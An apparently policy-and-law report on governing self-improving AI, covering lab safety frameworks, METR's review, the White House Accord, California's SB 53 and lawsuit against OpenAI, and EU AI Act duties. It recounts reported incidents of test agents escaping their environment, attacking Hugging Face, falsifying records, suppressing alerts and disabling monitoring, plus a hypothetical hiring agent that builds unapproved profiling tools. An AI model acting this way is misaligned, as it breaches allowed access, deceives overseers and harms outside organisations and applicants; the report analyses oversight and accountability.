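The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has levels for AI research. A model reaches one level if it has substantially accelerated AI progress, and another if it can fully automate the work of a research team. When a model reaches a relevant level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models at the advanced research levels. An internal governance body decides whether a safety case is adequate.

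The disagreement about self-improvement therefore has practical consequences. If AI has brought no significant speed-up, the company is below its acceleration level. If AI has been a major factor in recent gains, someone should at least check again whether the company has reached that level. The company itself collects and interprets the evidence, and it also bears the burden if it decides that it has reached the level.

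*Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* describes how a team of outsiders examined one of Google DeepMind's safety cases. The team members read the case separately, listed their concerns, tested its logic and then worked through four ways harm could occur. Google DeepMind clarified the case's main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the team. Reviewers with so little access can find flaws in an argument, but they can hardly establish whether the company's evidence is complete.

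The three laboratories' arrangements are similar in one important way:

| Laboratory | Who decides | On what evidence | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model; outside tests of the strongest models before release | The board, whose safety committee oversees the decisions |
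| Anthropic | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 policy | Its own tests and risk reports, with some outside review | The board |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body, under the 2025 framework | A safety case | Senior management at Google |

Under these rules, outsiders can test and criticise, but they can't overrule the company.

### What METR found

METR, the evaluation group whose staff took part in the Hugging Face review, has checked one of these self-assessments. On 20 October it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently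 ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This offers little reassurance when a company is trying to build more capable models, because safety that depends on a model's limited abilities rather than on strong safeguards does not last as those abilities grow. METR's agreement therefore covers the July models and is weak evidence about their successors. If Anthropic's methods would miss a higher risk, the company might still rate the risk as low in its next report after it has risen.

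METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing unflattering material to a reviewer that could publish its conclusions. But the review had no automatic consequences, so Anthropic could have carried on as before.

### How much time the delays gain

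The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of Anthropic's November measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The gain is small because Anthropic's researchers will keep improving their methods during the delay, and the later training run will use those improvements. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the gain.

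The 14-day wait does more because it applies again to every new frontier model:

| Measure, if companies keep it up | Postpones full automation of AI research by | Postpones automation of nearly all white-collar work by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. Amodei recommends that governments impose the longer wait on every frontier company, and it is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic is trying out. Amodei could reply that a company acting alone gives its competitors an advantage, whereas a law would slow them all. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

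A delay can also be useful even if powerful AI arrives on almost the same date. Anthropic said the purpose of its delay was to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and if it does both by January, the six weeks will have been worthwhile. A claim of success would be easier to believe if Anthropic published what it had planned to fix and let its embedded evaluators report which fixes worked.

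In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, though agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI has since said it will advocate international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. Until such a process exists, each company has to choose between slowing down alone and hoping the others will follow.

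### The White House Accord

Six of the companies did agree on who should check their controls when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments.

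The two-page Accord provides for four layers of checks on companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it gains access to systems it shouldn't.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff have fixed the problems they found.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
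4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

This would have helped at OpenAI in the summer, when nobody connected the warnings from May and June. The fourth layer makes a small group of directors responsible for connecting such reports. They would still need someone to pass the warnings up to them, and they would need to understand them.

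On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors should therefore be in place a month before there is a common standard to audit against. They can use January to learn how each company works, but any verdict that month would rest on the company's own rules or the auditor's judgment.

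Each company also hires its own auditor, so Ziosi and colleagues' warning about early audits, in which developers chose the assessor and defined the scope, applies here. The minimum standards could address much of this problem by guaranteeing the auditor access to internal models and the right to publish. An auditor who sees only released products would miss the work that matters most for self-improvement.

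The Accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that missed the December deadline would suffer some embarrassment, and directors who ignored an auditor's report would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about its findings. That record could matter a good deal in a lawsuit or to a state regulator. The signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

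### Prohibiting the work instead

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to set limits for the companies. In September 2026, they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

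People who argue for a ban use the same evidence as those who argue for better audits. If METR can't confirm that a company would notice a rising risk, a rule that lets the company continue until it notices one offers little protection. Lifland adds that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have the companies resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

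Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts much of this optimism without arguing for it. The complaint is fair on safety, given METR's findings about Anthropic's own evidence. Amodei's argument about authoritarian states is harder to dismiss, since a ban in the United States wouldn't bind a laboratory in China. Lifland partly answers it by proposing to use the pause to open negotiations, but the plan depends on China seeing the pause as a sign of seriousness rather than a chance to catch up.

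The magazine *Reason* raised a different objection in a November headline, which said the bill "Would Criminalize Today's AI". Any useful ban has to cover some systems weaker than superintelligence, because one that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. But if the listed traits are common in existing products, Congress would prohibit tools that many people already use, and courts would spend years deciding which ones.

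Casar's narrower proposal avoids part of that problem, but it would still have to specify which of the activities Amodei describes are prohibited. A law against all use of AI to improve AI would prohibit companies from having models write code for that purpose, which they have done for years. If the law prohibited only a model building its successor without human involvement, a company could easily evade it by having an engineer approve each step without reading it. A compulsory waiting period between finishing a model's training and first using it for research is easier to enforce because an inspector can compare the two dates. Amodei proposes such a period and also wants the government to have the power, under a defined procedure, to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over the judgments involved, since nobody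 can yet measure the risk well.

A ban or a waiting period would need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto, and he has resisted new safety rules. Whichever law Congress chose, someone would have to see what models were doing inside the companies before release. Embedded evaluators could do that if they also reported to the government and the company could not dismiss them.

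## California's AI safety law and its lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to give the state some information about how they use their models internally. The Hugging Face break-in happened ten months later. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in didn't meet the law's threshold for a compulsory report. In November the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway, using broader laws much older than AI agents.

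### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model that takes more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can pass the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table follows the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

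| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review it every year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | No later than the model's release |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
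| Send the same office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for such reports | Large developers | Monthly updates to the person who reported; quarterly reports to officers and directors |

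A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is, if it breaks the publication or reporting rules, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own framework. Outsiders can complain, as the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, did about OpenAI in September 2026, but only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

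The rule about frameworks turns a company's promises into legal duties. Because the company writes the framework itself, the rule also gives it a reason to promise less, so that it has fewer duties to breach. The company must publish and justify changes, which discourages it from quietly weakening a promise later but does little about a framework that was vague to begin with.

SB 53 is rather poorly suited to open-ended AI because it regulates models. If an agent rewrites its memory or tools but keeps the same model, as SE-Agent did, its developer probably doesn't have to publish a new report. Companies also don't have to publish a report on a model they use only internally, because the law counts a model as deployed only when outsiders can use it. The state gets the quarterly summaries, but they contain only what the company chose to assess, and the law exempts them from public records requests.

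SB 53's whistleblower rules might have helped at OpenAI, where staff saw warning signs weeks before the break-in. The rules protect employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Once such an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The on-call security staff who examined the June alert would probably qualify. An engineer who came across the agents' messages by chance might not, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of SB 53.

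### Why the break-in fell outside the law

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, two of which depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

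| What the law counts as an incident | What happened in July | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | The agents copied logins and code, and nobody reported an injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, but there were no reported deaths and no reported loss near $1 billion | No |
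| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody reported an injury | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents left their test environment, and some falsified records | Arguable |

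The last condition is the only one that doesn't require someone to have been harmed. OpenAI could argue that the agents got out through a technical flaw rather than by deceiving anyone, and that the falsified records never reached the logs its monitors used. Its argument that the test excused the behaviour would be weaker, because ExploitGym was meant to measure attacks on particular programs, not on OpenAI's controls. The episode would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacked another company without instructions, which seems like evidence of that, though a lawyer could reasonably disagree.

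A later episode may fit that condition better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were doing internal work, so the exception for tests would be harder to use. Even so, OpenAI would have had to report the episode only if the agents had used deception and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer judges this first, so the state may never hear of a case the developer decides not to report.

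The agents described so far have mostly harmed files, money and reputations, so requiring death or bodily injury makes less sense for them than for a car or a drug. An agent could wipe out several small companies' records and still cause far less than $1 billion in damage.

The lack of a reporting duty probably didn't delay the news in this case. OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents by 20 July and told the public on 21 July, while a 15-day deadline would not have expired until 4 August. But without the duty, the state didn't get an official report that it could have followed up with questions about May and June.

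### What the vetoed bill would have covered

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Eight of California's members of Congress had taken the unusual step of opposing it. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which is less strict. He told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, and he has a good case on incident reporting.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. An incident counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or certain kinds of damage worth at least $500 million, even if no one had been hurt. The increase could come from a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, or from a critical failure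 of technical or administrative controls.

OpenAI's responders discovered on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. If that counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that losing control of one of its own servers didn't demonstrably raise the risk of a disaster. The Attorney General's staff would also have been very unlikely to understand the problem and intervene within three days of a report. But OpenAI would have had to explain in writing, at about the time it restarted the tests, why its agents were attacking the company.

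A lower threshold could produce too many reports. If every laboratory had dozens of minor escapes a year, a small state office could easily overlook the important one. Legislators could require developers to report within three days when an agent reaches somebody else's system, and to list all other escapes quarterly. This rule would be easier to apply than a test of catastrophic risk because the developer would only have to establish where the agent went.

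OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in August 2026 it asked for amendments to make SB 53 stronger. The request raised the suspicion that stricter rules would burden its rivals. That depends mostly on which companies the rules covered. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford a reporting team, whereas a start-up that had just crossed the computing threshold might struggle. If legislators kept the $500 million revenue threshold for the new duties, OpenAI would gain little advantage over small companies, and the public would get better reporting even if the request was self-interested.

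### The case against OpenAI

Bonta's office announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company agreed to binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a summary of a Politico report in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

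The California Attorney General's Office filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100", placeholders for people or organisations that the state may identify later. The claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief" and hasn't yet had to prove any of them.

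Bonta alleges that:

- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, after deliberately leaving out or removing the safeguards it gives its public models.
- It told the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own policies.
- It ignored or missed signs before July that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.
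- Its agents also attacked or gained unauthorised access to other systems, including a foreign government's databases of sensitive health information.
- It obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

According to Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted summary, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for. If a court agreed, and if that document was also the framework OpenAI published under SB 53, the company might have violated the law even though the break-in didn't count as a critical safety incident.

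Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports his claim that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. That would leave more than 50 undisclosed, about two-thirds of the total. The figures don't show how serious those incidents were, and an agent that briefly opens a forbidden web page is very different from one that breaks into a company. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of them. The lack of disclosure matters more if OpenAI was reassuring people then about its control of these tests.

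Some of the facts may also be in dispute. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published timeline, its own monitoring tool raised the alarm, but only three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, so the state may be describing the same sequence loosely. The order of events matters for judging how well OpenAI's monitoring worked, and a court can use the logs to establish it.

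Bonta also argues that the agents' unpredictability doesn't make OpenAI less responsible, which bears on every developer of open-ended AI. He says the company knew that its models "do not behave predictably" and can act destructively to finish a task, so an attack of this kind was "entirely foreseeable". This is close to Thompson's view that people can be responsible for a common type of failure even if they didn't foresee the particular one. Bonta's argument is strong for agents breaking out of a test, because OpenAI had seen them do so in May and June. It is weaker for the way hundreds of agents organised themselves, which surprised researchers who study such behaviour.

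OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a longer statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company says that since July it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for disclosing further problems. It also says it has cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so.

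The point about other laboratories has some support. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a common practice can still be careless, and its being common doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own practice. The repairs since July count in OpenAI's favour when a court considers what to order, but they don't establish what the company knew when it restarted the tests.

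### What the state would have to prove

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and any one of the three is enough. To show fraud under this law, Bonta would need to show that OpenAI's public statements about its testing were likely to mislead people. He wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, or find a customer who had relied on the statements. To show that a practice was unlawful, he would have to show that OpenAI broke some other law. Unfairness is less clearly defined, but courts often weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness.

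The deception claim looks the easier of the two to prove. The state can compare OpenAI's statements about oversight with the company's own technical report, in which OpenAI admits that nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests. OpenAI's best defence may be the exact wording of its statements, because saying it has "robust" safeguards is vaguer, and so harder to prove false, than saying someone watches every test.

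A public nuisance is an interference with a right shared by a community or a substantial number of people, such as a factory polluting a town's drinking water. Bonta would have to show that the interference was substantial and unreasonable and that OpenAI created or helped create it. The break-in directly affected one company and five of its customers' datasets, so the state relies on the wider danger in its argument. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying that such models endanger "anything connected to the internet". *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

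This theory is harder to establish. The court would have to accept that a danger to internet users in general, most of whom lost nothing, interferes with a right they share. It may also worry about where liability would end, since any company that releases seriously flawed software exposes many strangers to some risk. Bonta can reply that OpenAI removed safeguards on purpose and kept testing after warnings, which software companies don't usually do.

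Neither claim requires the state to trace the harm to one employee or agent. A company acts through its staff, so the court can treat what the training, testing and security teams did as OpenAI's conduct. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and nobody was providing it, the deception claim doesn't depend on which team should have. For the nuisance claim, the state has to connect OpenAI's testing methods to the danger, but it doesn't need to know which of about 700 agents stole which password. The state therefore avoids most of the difficulty that researchers have in finding the decisive step in a log. It also avoids the problem of many hands, at least in holding the company accountable.

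However, the case could end without establishing who advised against stopping the run on 27 June or who approved the restart. Bonta may learn those names through the lawsuit, and the placeholders would let him add defendants. Smalley reports that Florida's Attorney General sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over a product they allegedly knew could harm consumers. Suing an executive makes it harder to treat a penalty as a business expense, but it also requires proving what that person did or knew.

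### What the state could win

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants the company to give up profits from those practices, return money or property it obtained improperly, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalty would be

$$80\times 2\times \$2{,}500=\$400{,}000$$

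That is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court could reach a much larger sum by counting every misleading statement, or every person who received one. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalty. The order could require separate logins, continuous monitoring and a named person who must approve a restart. The court could punish OpenAI for ignoring it.

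None of this is designed to compensate Hugging Face for rebuilding about a third of its systems. Restitution returns money that the defendant obtained, and OpenAI didn't obtain what Hugging Face spent on repairs. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim.

SB 53 adds to duties under other laws without replacing them, so the lawsuit doesn't conflict with it. A company can't treat compliance with SB 53 as a complete defence, and the state can act on an incident that SB 53 doesn't cover. But older and broader laws give developers less warning of what they must do, and are usually applied after the damage has happened.

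Bonta repeated his accusations in his 22 November newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In early December the case was still at its opening stage, with no reported ruling on any of the claims.

### What regulators need to check a company's claims

The dispute over the subpoena shows how much California depends on companies for information. Bonta says he asked for a full account of the incidents and got very little, while OpenAI says it cooperated. An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing the documents. SB 53 requires a company that publishes a redacted safety document to keep the redacted information for five years, but it doesn't give inspectors a right to enter the company and examine that information.

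The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and 11 others, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose evidence, because they have most of the technical expertise, and government bodies verify their claims. The report says California still has to make several decisions well, including which companies to cover, how much detail to require in companies' safety frameworks and how to sort incident reports by urgency. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules, so mistakes in California could spread.

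*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law supports this criticism. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't set a minimum standard for the assessors' access or let the state choose them. The events of 2026 support it too, since Bonta began investigating after OpenAI and Hugging Face had made a break-in public.

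The Carnegie report accepts that SB 53 is only a beginning and concludes that California needs a stronger system of independent evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates its own development. Incident information is the most urgent need, because evaluators who don't know about earlier failures may test for the wrong ones. The outside auditors promised under the White House Accord could supply some of that information, if California could see their findings.

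Regulators also need people who can understand the evidence, and there aren't many. One of the report's authors now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These moves show that the state is competing for specialists with the companies it has to check, though they don't discredit the report.

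California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law requires the office to combine the incidents and remove the companies' names. The summary may leave out the July break-in, the best-known AI incident of the year, because the state decided it fell below the reporting threshold. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 by the same date, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, so it doesn't have to reconsider what counts as an incident.

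## European law: duties along the supply chain and payment for harm

California's lawsuit could change how OpenAI tests its models, but it won't cover the cost of Hugging Face's repairs. The European Union has separate laws for preventing harm and compensating it. The AI Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) gives companies duties before anything goes wrong. The new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) determines who pays when a defective product injures people or damages their property. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

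### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, while a system is the finished thing that people use, such as a model combined with tools and instructions. In the furniture shop example, the laboratory is the provider of a general-purpose model, the software firm is the provider of a system, and the shop is the deployer.

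| Party | Main duties | Articles | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data | 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 55 | 2 August 2025 |
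| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, build in logs and human oversight, pass a conformity assessment before release, monitor the system afterwards | 8–17, 43, 72, 73 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, appoint trained overseers with authority, monitor the system, suspend it and tell the provider if it becomes dangerous, keep logs for at least six months | 26 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

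The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has taken more than $10^{25}$ calculations (Article 51), a tenth of California's threshold. A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the high-risk requirements, and the provider can often carry it out itself.

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national bodies that companies need were late. The duties will now apply first to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and later to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

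Deciding on refunds isn't a listed use, so the shop's agent isn't high-risk. The software firm must design it to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50), and both the firm and the shop must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI (Article 4). The second duty was stricter before the 2026 amendment, when they had to ensure that this understanding was sufficient. None of these rules would have required anyone to check whether the agent had started giving money away. The high-risk category depends on what people use a system for, but this agent is dangerous because it can spend money and changes what it does.

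Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, argues that deployers' duties are mostly procedural, and that the Act puts a multinational with its own lawyers and auditors in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform with an off-the-shelf tool. Article 26 does require more than paperwork, because the people who oversee a system must have the competence, training and authority to do it. But Terren is right that nobody checks beforehand whether a small firm employs such people. Some deployers, including public bodies, will also have to assess the effect on people's rights before they use a system and update the assessment when relevant facts change. That duty applies from 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

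### When a change creates new duties

*How to Allocate Responsibility Along the AI Value Chain*, a policy paper, points out that AI systems are rarely static. Lawyers therefore need to know which changes create new legal duties. For high-risk systems, the test is "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if the same deployer continues to use it.

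Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning: changes don't count as a substantial modification if the provider fixed them in advance, had them assessed and described them in the technical documentation. This works well for a credit-scoring system that adjusts its weights every month within stated limits, but it is awkward for open-ended AI, because a provider can't describe a tool that its agent hasn't created yet.

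The provider could describe limits on the changes instead. For example, it could state that the agent may write tools that read documents, may not add a new source of data, and must run every new tool through a fixed set of tests. Annex IV requires a "detailed description" of the planned changes, together with the technical means of keeping the system compliant. Limits backed by automatic tests would satisfy the second requirement better than the first, and a cautious regulator might not accept them. If the provider writes only that the agent may improve its tools, it has not fixed anything in advance.

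Someone else can also take over the provider's duties. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official online text, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

- They put their own name or trademark on it.
- They make a substantial modification to it, and it stays high-risk.
- They change the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

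The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still help its successor, and the 2026 amendment specifies that this includes handing over sufficient technical documentation, warning of known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores this condition in the terms of sale takes on all of a provider's duties and may get none of the information it needs to carry them out. That is a reasonable penalty for a company that read the condition, but it does not protect the people whose applications the company then rejects.

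Suppliers of parts have a lighter duty, which is to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system what information and access they will give the provider. Article 25(4) exempts anyone who publishes tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The author of a free OpenClaw skill would therefore have no duty under this rule to a firm that built the skill into a recruitment agent.

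General-purpose models have a different test, based on computing. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the original took $3\times10^{25}$ calculations, the threshold is $10^{25}$. A company that fine-tunes the model with $10^{22}$ calculations uses about 0.03% of the original amount, far below the threshold.

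Computing is easy to measure, and the threshold spares thousands of small firms from documenting minor adjustments. But the amount of computing used is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, because a short training run can remove much of a model's caution. The threshold also misses most self-modifying agents, because they rewrite their memory, instructions or tools without changing the model itself. SE-Agent, for example, became far less safe without any additional training.

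### An agent that rewrites its tools for six months

Suppose that in January 2028 a furniture chain starts using an agent to screen job applicants, which is a high-risk use. A software firm sells the agent under its own name and has passed the conformity assessment. The firm states in the documentation that the agent will write tools to read applications more accurately. That month the agent writes a tool that reads CVs faster. In March it writes a tool that looks up applicants' old social media posts, and starts marking down anyone who has complained about an employer. By the end of June it has 60 new tools, and nobody at either company has read them all.

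The January change was planned, so it isn't a substantial modification. The March change probably is, because the firm didn't foresee it and it affects both the risks the firm assessed under Article 9 and the accuracy that Article 15 requires. If so, the agent needs a new conformity assessment, but three people could each give a different answer about who must arrange it.

1. **The software firm is still the provider.** Article 25 transfers the duties only when a deployer or another third party makes the modification. The chain used the agent as sold, and the agent is not a legal person, so nobody outside the firm has modified anything.
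2. **The chain has become the provider.** It gave the agent access to the internet, left tool-writing switched on and kept using the results. On this view, it modified the system by means of the agent.
3. **The firm is the provider and needs no new assessment**, because it always planned for the agent to write tools.

The third account would make the rule meaningless, since any provider could escape reassessment by predicting that its system would change somehow. Of the other two, the first seems right if the chain followed the instructions. The firm designed an agent that rewrites itself, and it would be odd if that relieved the firm of its duties after a few months. The second account becomes stronger if the chain granted access that the firm had warned against, or if one of the chain's managers approved the social media tool.

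So the software firm is probably still the provider in June, but the AI Act doesn't settle it. The Act has rules for people who modify systems and for changes planned in advance, but none for an unplanned change that a system makes to itself. A court or the Commission will have to decide how to treat such changes. Until then, the chain and the firm can agree in their contract who pays for a new assessment, but a regulator that considers one of them the provider doesn't have to follow their agreement.

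Both companies also have duties that could have led them to catch the problem in March. Article 26 requires the chain to monitor the agent, and Article 72 requires the firm to collect information on how the agent performs after release. If the agent had sent each new tool to the firm before using it, one engineer could have stopped the social media tool the same day.

The case is simpler if the agent started out answering customers' questions and a manager then used it to screen applicants. The chain is then the provider because it changed the agent's intended purpose. The case is more complicated if the firm put the agent on the market before December 2027, because the high-risk rules cover such older systems only if their design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply (Article 111). The firm would then want to argue that a tool the agent writes for itself isn't a change in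 design.

### Research and models that stay inside a company

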